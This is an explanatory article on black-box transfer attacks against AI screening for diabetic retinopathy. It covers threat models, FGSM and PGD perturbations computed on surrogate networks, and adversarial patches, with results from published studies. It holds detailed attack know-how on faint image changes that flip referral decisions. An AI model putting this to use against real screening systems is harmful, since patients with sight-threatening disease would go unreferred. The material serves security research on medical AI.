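# Black-box transfer attacks on AI screening for diabetic retinopathy, and how attacker knowledge changes their effect

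## Retinal screening AI and what an attacker may know

Diabetic retinopathy is the damage that high blood sugar does to the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Bone (2026), in *Diabetic retinopathy*, describes it as a leading cause of blindness, especially in working-age adults. About 589 million people had diabetes in 2024, and roughly 30% of people with diabetes have some retinopathy, according to Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy*. Early treatment can save sight, so health services regularly photograph the eyes of people with diabetes, and in a growing number of places software reads the photographs.

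Retinal screening software is an image classifier, and a deliberately computed change to an image's pixels can flip a classifier's answer even when the change is too faint for a person to notice. The altered image is called an adversarial example. Computing one directly requires the classifier's parameters, the internal numbers it learned in training, which outsiders rarely have. An outsider can instead train a similar model, called the surrogate, and compute the change on that, hoping it also fools the real system, called the target. This is a black-box transfer attack. Its chance of success depends on how closely the surrogate resembles the target, and therefore on what the attacker knows.

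### Grades and the referral threshold

Most research on retinal classifiers uses the International Clinical Diabetic Retinopathy scale, which has five grades. *Comparing the International Clinical Diabetic Retinopathy (ICDR) severity scale* (Cleland, 2023) lists the signs that define each grade.

| Grade | Name | What the photograph shows | Referable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No retinopathy | A normal retina | No |
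| 1 | Mild | Microaneurysms only (tiny bulges in the smallest vessels, visible as red dots) | No |
| 2 | Moderate | Also small haemorrhages, hard exudates (yellow deposits from leaking vessels) or cotton-wool spots (pale patches), but no sign of grade 3 | Yes |
| 3 | Severe | Many haemorrhages in all four quarters of the retina, veins that look like strings of beads, or abnormal small vessels within the retina | Yes |
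| 4 | Proliferative | Fragile new vessels, or bleeding in front of the retina | Yes |

Referable retinopathy usually means grade 2 or worse. *Extending the diabetic retinopathy screening intervals in Singapore* reports that in Singapore's programme, patients at grade 2 see a specialist within three months and those at grade 4 within a week, while those below grade 2 return for another photograph a year later. A few small spots can separate grade 1 from grade 2, and so determine whether a doctor examines the eye.

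The threshold for referral varies slightly. *FOCUS* (Restrepo, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for retinal models, also counts eyes with suspected macular oedema as referable, since this swelling at the centre of the retina can threaten sight at any grade of retinopathy. England uses its own scale, on which the "background" grade includes the milder end of international grade 2. Patients at that level return to routine screening unless they also have disease at the macula. Two competent classifiers can therefore disagree about referral for the same photograph because their developers trained them to apply different referral criteria.

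### From a photograph to a referral

A colour fundus photograph reaches a classifier as a grid of numbers. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, tested transfer attacks on classifiers of an ordinary kind, so their set-up is a good one to follow. They cut each photograph down to the visible part of the retina and rescaled it to 512 by 512 pixels. With three colour values for each pixel, that leaves 786,432 numbers. Call them x. A neural network f passes x through many layers of arithmetic, using millions of stored numbers, its weights θ, and the last layer produces a single score:

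s = f(x; θ), where s lies between 0 and 1.

If s reaches a threshold that the developer has chosen, the output is "refer".

The developer trains the network on photographs that people have already graded, without specifying what a haemorrhage looks like. An algorithm adjusts the weights, θ, a little at a time until photographs of grades 2 to 4 tend to score near 1 and those of grades 0 and 1 near 0.

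Some commercial products work differently. In 2018, IDx-DR became the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised in any field of medicine. It takes four photographs per patient, and one algorithm checks their quality. Separate detectors then look for microaneurysms, haemorrhages and exudates, and a further model combines their findings into one result for the patient, according to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). The user of a commercial system may never see a score. AEYE-DS, another American product, returns "detected" or "not detected", or no result if the photographs are still too poor after six attempts, according to *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*.

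Three AI systems for diabetic retinopathy screening have FDA clearance as of 2026. Singapore runs one called SELENA+ nationally alongside human graders, and Scotland has used automated triage since 2011. In England, people still grade the photographs. A first grader looks at every set, a second sees those that show damage or are hard to read, and a third settles disagreements. The UK National Screening Committee's *UK NSC consults on use of artificial intelligence* (2026) confirmed in May that the committee did not recommend automated grading at that point. The committee opened a consultation, which ran until 3 August, on a new evidence review. The review concluded that some systems were as good as the first human grader and ready for trials in the health service.

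The products differ a great deal in accuracy. Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues (2025), in *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, ran eight of them on about 200,000 London screening visits. The systems caught between 83.7% and 98.7% of referable cases and wrongly flagged between 4.3% and 61.4% of patients with no visible retinopathy. The researchers were evaluating the software for triage, in which it clears low-risk patients and human graders review the rest.

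The case for the software is stronger where specialists are scarce. In a trial at 24 Tanzanian hospitals, 35.9% of patients with referable disease reached a specialist clinic within eight weeks when AI gave results immediately, compared with 18.2% under usual care, where results came by telephone weeks later. The International Centre for Eye Health's *Artificial Intelligence for DR detection in LMICs* reports that Tanzania's health ministry has since committed to AI screening in several regions.

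### A public collection that anyone can train on

In 2015 Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, released 88,702 fundus photographs from EyePACS, an American retinal screening network. People had graded each photograph from 0 to 4. Kaggle supplied 35,126 for training and 53,576 for testing. Bortsova and colleagues merged the two sets, then used 88% of the photographs to develop models and 12% (10,644) to test them. They split the photographs by patient, so that one of a patient's eyes was never used for development and the other for testing.

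Training a competent retinal classifier used to require a partner hospital and a team of graders. An attacker can now do it with a graphics card and a download of the Kaggle collection. If the developer of the target also used that collection, the attacker can train on the same photographs. Bortsova and colleagues also put their code and all their trained networks online so that others could reproduce their work. Attackers can now use other public collections too, and Restrepo and colleagues built their benchmark from ten of these.

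### Reading an AUC

Attack results on these classifiers are usually reported as an AUC, short for "area under the curve". This is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen diseased photograph a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with a tie counting as half.

In this example, photographs A and B show diseased retinas, and C and D show healthy ones. Matching each diseased retina with each healthy one gives four pairs: A–C, A–D, B–C and B–D. The scores below are invented.

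| | A (diseased) | B (diseased) | C (healthy) | D (healthy) | Pairs in the right order | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |
| Partly successful attack | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1 of 4 | 0.25 |
| Fully successful attack | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 |

Before the attack, the model misranks only the pair B–C, in which the healthy photograph scores higher than the diseased one. Over many photographs, random scoring would rank half of all pairs correctly, for an AUC of 0.5. An attack can make the ranking worse than random. If the alterations lower the scores of diseased photographs and raise those of healthy ones enough that the model ranks more pairs wrongly than correctly, the AUC falls below 0.5. At an AUC of 0, every diseased photograph scores below every healthy one, so the scores still separate the two groups perfectly, but in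 reverse order.

The number of patients a system misses depends on its referral threshold, which the AUC does not take into account. With a threshold of 0.5, the system in the first row of the table misses patient B and refers C unnecessarily. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 means it misses nobody, but the AUC is still 0.75. Even an AUC of 0 is compatible with missing no disease. If the diseased photographs score 0.6 and 0.7 and the healthy ones 0.8 and 0.9, a threshold of 0.5 refers all four people. At the same threshold, a system that scores the diseased photographs 0.3 and 0.4 and the healthy ones 0.1 and 0.2 has an AUC of 1 but misses both diseased patients. An AUC after an attack therefore measures how badly the ranking has suffered, but calculating the number of missed patients requires the scores and the threshold.

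The gap between laboratory and clinical results exists even without an attacker. In a laboratory test, a system almost identical to IDx-DR had an AUC of 0.980. In the clinical trial by Abràmoff and colleagues, IDx-DR found 173 of 198 patients with more than mild disease and missed 25. The two results are not directly comparable, because the trial's reference diagnoses came from better photographs than the software received. Still, no one could have predicted the 25 missed patients from the AUC.

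### Stating what the attacker wants, can do and knows

A claim that a system is vulnerable means little unless it specifies the attacker. Security researchers do this with a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, capability and knowledge. A threat model also makes a claim of robustness testable, because a critic can check whether an attack that breaks the system stayed within the stated limits. Bortsova and colleagues knew of no earlier study of attacks on medical imaging that had explicitly described a threat model.

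The attack in their threat model is untargeted, meaning that the attacker's goal is any misclassification. A targeted attack aims for one particular wrong answer. When the only possible answers are "refer" and "do not refer", the two kinds of attack are the same for a single photograph because there is only one wrong answer. They differ over a whole test set, where an untargeted attack hides disease in some photographs and fakes it in others. Together, these errors can drive the AUC towards 0, but a real attacker might want only one of them.

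Bortsova and colleagues assume an attacker who can change only the input photograph, and only once the target network is in use, so the attacker cannot tamper with its training. The change must be very subtle or invisible to the eye. The attacker cannot submit trial photographs to the target. The researchers also assume that the altered image goes straight into the network, with no camera software or file compression in between to disturb it.

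Knowledge is where threat models differ most. In a white-box attack the attacker has the target's weights and can calculate, for every pixel, whether making it slightly lighter or darker increases the target's error. The standard methods, FGSM and PGD, are recipes for using that calculation. In a black-box attack the attacker lacks the weights. That one word leaves everything else open, so it helps to take the possible kinds of knowledge separately:

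- Weights: the numbers θ that training produced. Whoever holds them, along with the network they belong to, can skip the surrogate and attack the target directly.
- Architecture: the layout of the network f, meaning how many layers it has and how they connect. Many developers take a published design, such as Inception-v3 or Densenet-121, the two that Bortsova and colleagues used.
- Starting weights: the values of θ before training on retinas began. They may be random, or they may come from earlier training on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. ImageNet weights for popular designs are public files, so an attacker who guesses this choice correctly can start from exactly the same numbers as the developer did.
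- Training images: which photographs the developer used, how many, and with what grades. The attacker may have the same ones, others from the same source, or only photographs from different cameras and patients.
- Preprocessing: how the system crops, resizes and rescales a photograph before the network receives it. An alteration computed for a 512-pixel image may blur away if the target works at another size.
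- Permission to query: whether the attacker can submit photographs and see the answers, how many times, and whether the answer is a score or a bare verdict. Bortsova and colleagues list this under capability, but every answer also reveals something about the target. EyeArt, one of the FDA-cleared products, is cloud software that takes uploaded photographs and returns a recommendation, according to *Comparison of Validity and Reliability of Manual Consensus Grading vs. Automated AI*, so any user with an account has at least this much.
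- True label: whether the photograph really shows referable disease. FGSM and PGD in their usual form need it, because they push the score away from the correct answer. For a Kaggle photograph the attacker can look it up. For a new patient the attacker needs a grader's opinion, or has to trust the surrogate's own reading.

Attackers who lack the target's weights can differ widely in what else they know. One may know the preprocessing and that the target is an Inception-v3 network, initialized from ImageNet weights and trained on Kaggle photographs. This attacker can repeat the development process and train a model that closely resembles the target, differing mainly because of chance events in training. Another may face a product with an unpublished design and a private archive of training photographs, and be unable to send it any test images. The literature calls both attacks black-box. Black-box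 attackers also do not fall on a single scale between these two, because access to the target can vary separately from knowledge of its design. An attacker with unlimited queries and no knowledge of the architecture is also a black-box attacker, and can build an alteration from the target's outputs without training a surrogate on retinal photographs.

Bortsova and colleagues tested only part of this range of attacker knowledge. They varied the architecture, the starting weights and the training photographs. The attacker never had access to the target's weights and could not query it, but always had the true label, used the target's preprocessing, and trained on photographs from the same Kaggle collection, though not always the same photographs. Even their least informed attacker knew much more than an outsider attacking a commercial product would.

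## How a transfer attack is built

In a transfer attack, the attacker obtains a surrogate model, uses it to calculate how each pixel of a photograph should change, makes those changes, and submits the altered photograph to the target model. A white-box attacker would run the same calculation using the target's weights instead of the surrogate's.

### Obtaining the surrogate

The simplest way to get a surrogate is to train one as a developer would, on public photographs such as the Kaggle collection. Bortsova and colleagues built all their surrogates this way. The attacker doesn't interact with the target until the attack, so the target's operator has nothing to notice beforehand.

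An attacker who can query the target can also train a substitute model to imitate it. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) describes a method in which the attacker generates artificial images, submits them to the target, and trains the substitute on the target's answers. The attacker then works out which changes to an image most affect the substitute's output and uses that to choose further images to submit. The target's answers serve as the labels, so nobody has to grade the images.

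In *Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks*, Raj, Swaika and colleagues (2025) tried to copy models under conditions close to those of a commercial product. One target looked for gallbladder cancer in ultrasound images and answered each query with only a label, as screening products like AEYE-DS do. The researchers had 15,800 frames from public ultrasound videos and limited themselves to 5,000 queries. They trained a first copy on the target's 5,000 answers, used it to predict labels for the remaining frames, and trained a final copy on both sets of labels. The closest copy agreed with the target on 80% of test images, but it classified only 73% of the images correctly, compared with 90% for the target. The experiment did not test how well an attack computed on such a copy would transfer to the target.

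Tests of transfer attacks often give the attacker more help than the word "black-box" implies. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, found that existing methods rely on the target's training data and on knowing how many classes the target has. An attacker would know the number of classes in a referral classifier, but the training photographs may well be secret. Most studies of medical images have nevertheless given the attacker these photographs.

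### From the loss to an altered photograph

During training, a number called the loss measures how wrong the network is about a photograph. Bortsova and colleagues used binary cross-entropy, a standard loss for a network that produces one score, s:

L = −log s, if the photograph shows referable disease (y = 1)

L = −log(1 − s), if it does not (y = 0)

For a photograph of a diseased retina, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a score of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. A developer adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss without changing the photographs, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the photograph to raise the loss.

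The attacker needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the photograph, written ∇ₓL. This is a list with one entry for each of the 786,432 numbers in the photograph, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that number increases. Ordinary training software can calculate the whole list in a single backward pass through the network.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned the gradient into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM:

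x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f′(x; θ′), y))

- x is the original photograph and x_adv the altered one.
- f′ is the surrogate's architecture and θ′ its weights. In a white-box attack these would be the target's own f and θ.
- y is the true label, 1 for referable disease and 0 otherwise.
- sign(...) discards the size of each gradient entry and keeps its direction, as +1 or −1 (an entry of exactly zero stays zero).
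- ε is the perturbation size, the amount by which each number in the photograph moves.

A model with four pixels is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose that the surrogate multiplies the pixels by the weights 3, −2, 1 and −1, adds up the results to get its score, and refers the patient if the score is at least 0.5. The photograph shows disease, so the loss rises when the score falls. FGSM therefore darkens the pixels with positive weights and lightens those with negative weights. With ε = 0.02:

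| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 3 | −2 | 1 | −1 | |
| Original value | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Change | −0.02 | +0.02 | −0.02 | +0.02 | −0.14 |
| Altered value | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.46 |

Changing each pixel by at most 0.02 lowered the score by 0.14 and changed the result from "refer" to "do not refer". The drop equals ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, or 0.02 × (3 + 2 + 1 + 1). The attacker then submits the same four altered values to the target. The target's score also falls if its weights mostly have the same signs as the surrogate's.

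Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to explain why faint changes can have large effects. If the model has n inputs and its weights have an average size of m, FGSM can shift the output by εmn, where ε is the largest change to any input. The shift grows with the number of pixels even if ε stays the same. Random noise of the same strength does much less because its effects mostly cancel. If all the weights are about the same size, noise with random signs typically shifts the output by only εm√n. For a 512 by 512 colour photograph, √n is about 887, so FGSM would move a linear model's output nearly 900 times as far as random noise. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the attack to work.

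Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes several smaller steps and recalculates the gradient before each one:

x⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾ = clip( x⁽ⁱ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f′(x⁽ⁱ⁾; θ′), y)) )

Here x⁽ⁱ⁾ is the photograph after i steps, and α is the step size. The clip function keeps each pixel value within ε of its value in the original photograph. In the four-pixel model the gradient's signs never change, so two steps of 0.01 give exactly the FGSM result, and clipping cancels any further steps. In a deep network the gradient changes as the photograph does. PGD recalculates it at each step and can adjust the direction of its changes, whereas FGSM changes every pixel using only the gradient at the starting point.

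Both formulas contain y, the true label. In a network with a single score, using the wrong label reverses FGSM's change to every pixel. An attacker who mistakes a diseased eye for a healthy one will therefore raise its score and make a correct referral more likely. Bortsova and colleagues ruled out this error by supplying the true label. Using the true label can also cause what *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) calls label leaking, in which networks trained on adversarial examples sometimes classify altered images more accurately than clean ones because they have learned to recognise traces of the label in the noise.

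### The networks and photographs in the main experiments

Bortsova and colleagues trained their Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121 networks in the same way for all their retinal experiments. They balanced referable and non-referable cases in each training batch, and flipped and rotated the photographs to add variety.

The researchers randomly split the development photographs into two halves with no patients in common, d1 (39,030 photographs) and d2 (39,028). To study small training sets, they also drew a random half of d2 (19,514) and a random tenth of d1 (3,906). They could then train a surrogate on the target's exact training photographs, or on an equally large set that shared none of them, while keeping everything else the same.

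Even when target and surrogate have the same architecture in these experiments, they are two separately trained networks with different weights.

### How much the photograph has to change

The researchers first tested how the damage depends on ε. Every network in this experiment started from random weights and trained on d1, so the attacker had the target's training photographs. Each of the two architectures served as both target and surrogate, which gave four pairings. The results below are averages over these pairings. Without an attack, the AUC was 0.86.

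Bortsova and colleagues measured ε on pixel values rescaled to run from −1 to 1. An ordinary image file divides this 2-unit range into 255 steps, so ε = 0.02 is about 2.5 grey levels.

| ε | Grey levels (of 255) | AUC after FGSM | AUC after PGD | AUC with FGSM noise shuffled | AUC with PGD noise shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.3 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| 0.02 | 2.5 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
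| 0.03 | 3.8 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| 0.04 | 5.1 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 0.05 | 6.4 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| 0.06 | 7.7 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.73 | 0.84 |

The shuffled columns are a control. Any noise might harm a classifier by hiding small lesions, so the researchers moved the values in each adversarial pattern to random positions and tested the target again. The shuffled noise is as strong as the original, but its changes to the pixels no longer line up with the gradient. This alignment matters in the four-pixel example, where the six ways to arrange two darkened and two lightened pixels change the score by anything from −0.14 to +0.14, with an average of zero.

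At ε = 0.02, the shuffled noise lowered the target's AUC by only 0.01, while the same noise unshuffled lowered it by 0.42 with FGSM and 0.30 with PGD. Almost all the damage at this size therefore came from the arrangement of the noise. With stronger noise, the arrangement accounted for a smaller share of the damage. At ε = 0.06, shuffled FGSM noise lowered the AUC of the DenseNet-121 targets from 0.84 to 0.66, so part of FGSM's effect there is ordinary image corruption. Raising ε above 0.04 also did not make FGSM more effective.

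### Why one step can beat twenty

PGD did worse here even though it is the stronger attack on the network that supplies the gradients. Kurakin and colleagues saw the same pattern on everyday photographs in 2016 and recommended single-step methods for black-box attacks. The usual explanation is overfitting. According to *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018), an iterative attack fits its changes so closely to the surrogate's weights that they rarely work on other networks, while a single step is too crude to fit any network closely. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Better Transferability via Masking Unimportant Parameters* (2023) describes an analogy in which the surrogate corresponds to training data and the target to test data. In its example, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate and Inception-v4 as the target, FGSM succeeded on 28.2% of images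 and its iterative version on 22.8%.

Another explanation for FGSM's better transfer is that its noise is stronger. FGSM moves every pixel by the full ε, while an iterative attack may push a pixel up in one step and down in the next, leaving it short of the limit. In *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2022) pointed out that researchers often give iterative attacks just enough steps to reach ε if every step goes the same way. When Zhang's team allowed more steps, the total noise grew and the iterative attack eventually transferred better than FGSM. They concluded that the iterative attack's weaker noise explains at least part of FGSM's advantage.

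In the retinal attack, Bortsova and colleagues ran PGD for 20 steps of 0.01, enough to cover the distance to ε = 0.02 ten times over. FGSM still lowered AUC by 0.12 more on average, so a shortage of steps does not explain PGD's weaker result. But their supplement, which reports each pair of networks separately, shows that PGD was sometimes stronger. When both target and surrogate were Inception-v3, PGD overtook FGSM at ε = 0.04, with an AUC of 0.15 against 0.25. At ε = 0.06, AUC fell to 0.07 under PGD but rose to 0.30 under FGSM. PGD was also stronger between several pairs of pretrained networks.

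PGD did worse than FGSM even between two DenseNet-121 networks, where one might expect close fitting to do no harm because the designs match. At ε = 0.06, the target's AUC was 0.40 under PGD and 0.32 under FGSM. The choice of surrogate matches the results better than whether the networks share a design. At the same ε, PGD computed on Inception-v3 beat FGSM against one target and roughly tied with it against the other, while PGD computed on DenseNet-121 lost to FGSM against both. In the supplement's comparison with the original photographs, those altered using DenseNet-121 looked no more changed at ε = 0.06 than at 0.04, so the attack may not have used the larger change allowed. This fits the noise-strength explanation, although the researchers did not test it.

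The choice between these two methods matters less now that there are stronger attacks. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared over a hundred transfer attacks on everyday photographs. With a ResNet-50 as surrogate, the plain iterative attack fooled the surrogate on 99.6% of images but an Inception-v3 target on only 17.7%. FGSM fooled them on 49.2% and 32.8%. Wang and colleagues attribute the iterative attack's poor transfer to overfitting, but they ran it with ten steps of one-tenth of ε, the setting that Zhang and colleagues had criticised. The best attack in the comparison, which applies random transformations and perturbations as it computes the gradient, fooled the same target on 98.7% of images. The test allowed changes of 16 grey levels, about six times the size that Bortsova and colleagues settled on, so it is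 weak evidence about faint noise on a retinal image. But the retinal experiments used two of the simplest attacks, and someone using current methods could probably do more damage at the same ε.

### Whether a person would notice

To judge how visible the noise was, Bortsova and colleagues' first authors compared a sample of altered photographs with the originals. On retinal photographs, they found the noise almost imperceptible at ε = 0.02 and noticeable at larger sizes. The team also calculated the structural similarity index (SSIM) for every test image. SSIM compares the structure of two images, to which human vision is thought to be especially sensitive, and equals 1 when they are identical. At ε = 0.02, the average SSIM for retinal photographs was 0.92 with FGSM and 0.94 or 0.95 with PGD, depending on the surrogate. At ε = 0.06, it was below 0.6 with FGSM.

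SSIM does not always match what people can see. The researchers ran the same experiments on chest X-rays, where they could already see the noise at ε = 0.02. Yet at that noise level the X-rays had a higher SSIM than the retinal photographs, 0.95 against 0.92 with FGSM. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has established an SSIM value below which people notice a change, and this result suggests that no single value would work for every kind of image.

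The claim that these attacks are nearly invisible is based on the researchers' own visual judgment, since no clinicians took part. They write that the best test would be a blinded study with medical experts, which they did not run. Its result is hard to predict. The researchers knew which photograph was altered and could compare it with the original, which a grader in a clinic could not do. But a grader has seen thousands of retinas and might find a faint texture odd when a computer scientist would not. The researchers chose ε = 0.02 for their remaining experiments because it was the largest size that still looked subtle to them on every kind of image they tested. For most of those experiments, their main figures are averages of FGSM and PGD results.

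### Are medical classifiers easier to attack?

Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) argued in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* that medical classifiers are easier to fool than classifiers of everyday images. They trained a ResNet-50 on the Kaggle retinal photographs and attacked it using its own gradients. With ε at 1/255, FGSM cut its accuracy from 91% to about 1%, and PGD cut it to zero. If that limit applied after the inputs were rescaled to the range −1 to 1, it allowed each pixel value to change by only half a grey level. They wrote that attacks on everyday images often need an ε above 8/255.

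They offered two reasons. Some medical images are full of biological texture, which creates large areas where small changes affect the network's output. The more important reason, they thought, is that developers use networks built for a thousand categories of everyday objects on much simpler medical tasks. This makes the loss rise very steeply around each image, so a tiny change to the image can increase the loss greatly.

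The comparison with everyday images is not quite fair, because the 8/255 figure is for targeted attacks, which must produce one particular wrong answer out of many. The retinal attack only had to switch the answer between two options.

Ma and colleagues also found that detectors that examined the classifier's internal activity could separate altered from clean retinal photographs almost perfectly, in most cases with an AUC above 0.99. But they tested these detectors, like the attacks, only in the white-box setting.

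Bortsova and colleagues replied that attacking a model is harder without its weights. In their black-box experiment, the average AUC was still 0.56 with FGSM and 0.72 with PGD at ε = 0.01, about two and a half times Ma and colleagues' 1/255. When the attacks became highly effective, a person could see the noise. They concluded that medical systems may not be very easy to attack in a black-box setting. They added that comparing different kinds of image by ε alone can mislead, because the same amount of noise may be invisible on one and obvious on another.

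The two results are compatible, since white-box access makes any attack easier. The networks also differed: Ma and colleagues started theirs from ImageNet weights, whereas the perturbation-size experiment behind the reply used only randomly initialised networks. This matters because a surrogate that shares the target's pretraining does far more damage at ε = 0.02.

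## An attacker who can rebuild nearly the same model

A transfer attack is easiest when the attacker can build a near-duplicate of the target model by repeating its development. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) tested this case on retinal photographs, chest X-rays and close-up photographs of skin lesions, and warned that such attacks could be used for medical fraud. Their retinal classifier correctly classified 91.0% of unaltered photographs, but only 0.01% of photographs that had been faintly altered using the near-duplicate.

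### Two networks from one recipe

The target was a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer network design. The researchers started from ImageNet weights and fine-tuned the network on retinal photographs to separate grades 2 to 4 from grades 0 and 1. They merged the two parts of the Kaggle collection and split the images by patient, in the proportions that Bortsova and colleagues later copied. During training they rotated and flipped the photographs and used Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. They did not tune the training settings, because their initial ones already gave respectable results. The finished network had an AUC of 0.910.

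For the black-box attack, they trained another network with the same architecture and computed the alterations on it. They took this set-up from earlier research on the robustness of image classifiers. They describe the surrogate as "independently-trained" but do not state which photographs it was trained on. This matters because a surrogate trained on the target's own photographs helps the attacker a great deal.

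Other evidence suggests that the photographs were the same. *adversarial medicine*, the first author's code page for the project, describes a single split of each collection into training and test images. It offers "separately trained" weights for the surrogates but mentions no separate training set. Bortsova and colleagues list the experiment among the earlier black-box studies of medical images, all of which, they write, assumed that the attacker and developer had the same data.

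The attacker's knowledge therefore looked like this:

| What the attacker might know | In this experiment |
|---|---|
| Weights | Hidden |
| Architecture | Known exactly (ResNet-50) |
| Starting weights | Known exactly (ImageNet) |
| Training images | Almost certainly the same photographs |
| Preprocessing | The same for both networks |
| Permission to query | None needed |
| True label | Supplied |

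Because the two networks had so much in common, they differed mainly through chance, such as the order in which each received the photographs and the random rotations and blends applied during training. Some security researchers would call this a grey-box attack and keep "black-box" for attackers who do not know the design either.

### The size of the alteration

The faint attack was PGD with 20 steps and ε = 0.02. Bortsova and colleagues used pixel values from −1 to 1, so this ε is about 2.5 grey levels. It would be about 5 if the values ran from 0 to 1.

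The paper gives no scale, but judging by the published code, the limit was almost certainly about 2.5 grey levels. *craft_attack_patch.py*, a script for a different attack in the same project, keeps pixel values between −1 and 1. It loads its target and surrogate from the same model files as the PGD program, and a network's input has to be on the scale used in training. Like Bortsova and colleagues, Finlayson and colleagues judged by eye how visible the noise was, and they described it as imperceptible.

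### Almost every answer wrong

Finlayson and colleagues reported accuracy and average confidence as well as AUC. Confidence is the probability the network assigns to its prediction, whether or not the prediction is correct. The table shows their retinal results, including those for a visible patch.

| Photographs given to the target | AUC | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.910 | 91.0% | 90.4% |
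| Altered by white-box PGD | 0.000 | 0% | 100% |
| Altered by black-box PGD | 0.002 | 0.01% | 90.9% |
| With a patch made from a real photograph | 0.828 | 78.5% | 80.8% |
| With a white-box adversarial patch | 0.000 | 0.3% | 99.2% |
| With a black-box adversarial patch | 0.000 | 3.9% | 97.5% |

Hiding the weights barely changed the result of PGD. The test set contained at least 10,000 photographs, so an accuracy of 0.01% means one or two correct answers. The AUC of 0.002 is a little high for so few correct answers, unless referable disease was rare, so one of the two figures may be slightly off. By either figure, the classifier failed on practically every photograph.

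Accuracy is useful here because it measures how often referral decisions are wrong, which AUC does not. If accuracy is zero, AUC must also be zero, because every diseased photograph scores below the referral threshold and every healthy one above it. But many decisions can still be correct when AUC is near zero. Black-box PGD cut the skin-lesion classifier's AUC to 0.071, yet the classifier still labeled 37.9% of images correctly. In the retinal test, by contrast, the target model's decisions would have sent home nearly everyone with referable disease and referred nearly everyone without it.

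A clinic that sent low-confidence results to a human grader would have caught few of the photographs altered by black-box PGD, because average confidence on them was 90.9%, compared with 90.4% on unaltered photographs. Flagging suspiciously high confidence might work better against the white-box attack, where the average reached 100.0%, but the transferred attack produced no comparable rise in average confidence.

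The same method worked less well on the other kinds of image. Black-box PGD reduced accuracy to 15.1% for the chest X-ray classifier and 37.9% for the skin classifier, whereas white-box PGD reduced both to zero. The researchers do not explain the difference, but it shows that training a near-duplicate does not guarantee the near-perfect transfer seen on retinal photographs.

### A patch that anyone could see

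PGD computes new noise for each photograph, so the attacker must have the digital file before the classifier receives it. Finlayson and colleagues also tried an adversarial patch, a conspicuous round pattern that covers part of the photograph. The attacker computes the patch once and can then paste it onto any photograph.

The patch has no limit ε. Inside the circle, the pixels can take any value at all. The attacker looks for the patch p that maximises

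E[ log P(ŷ | A(p, X, L, T)) ]

- X is a photograph from the training set.
- L is the position of the patch, and T its rotation and size.
- A(p, X, L, T) is the photograph with the patch pasted on.
- P(ŷ | ...) is the probability that the network gives to ŷ, the answer the attacker wants.
- E is the average over many photographs, positions, rotations and sizes.

In the published script, the patch starts blank. The program pastes it onto a small batch of photographs, each time at a random place, angle and size, and measures how far the network is from giving the desired answer. It then adjusts the patch's pixels to bring that answer closer, without changing the network's weights, and repeats the process with the next batch. Because each adjustment is based on the average result across a batch, the search tends to find patterns that work almost anywhere, rather than only on one photograph or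 in one position.

The researchers set the patch's scale to 0.4, which in the script makes it 40% as wide as the image and covers about an eighth of the picture. A patch that large could harm a classifier just by hiding lesions, so they made a control patch from a real photograph, choosing the one that the network most confidently assigned to the wrong answer. This is a demanding control, since a patch meant to make a healthy eye look diseased may contain real signs of disease. The control lowered accuracy from 91.0% to 78.5%, while the adversarial patch computed on the surrogate lowered it to 3.9%. Covering part of the retina, even with misleading retinal tissue, therefore accounts for only a small part of the damage.

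On retinal photographs, the patch lost slightly more effectiveness than PGD when transferred from surrogate to target. On skin lesions it lost less than PGD, and the target's accuracy was 1.37% under the transferred patch, compared with 37.9% under PGD. The patch may therefore be the more dependable method for an attacker who can accept a visible change to the image, although three classifiers are too few to establish a rule.

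The script *craft_attack_patch.py* is for skin lesions, but the code page describes the retinal version as similar. It pastes a "healthy" patch only onto diseased images and a "diseased" patch only onto healthy ones, then combines the results. The 3.9% accuracy therefore applies to an attacker who knows which patch each photograph needs. An attacker who wants the same answer for every patient would need only one patch, and would not have to know the diagnosis or see the photograph beforehand. If that patch turned every answer into "refer", the attack would succeed, but accuracy would be much higher than 3.9% because the diseased eyes would still be classified correctly.

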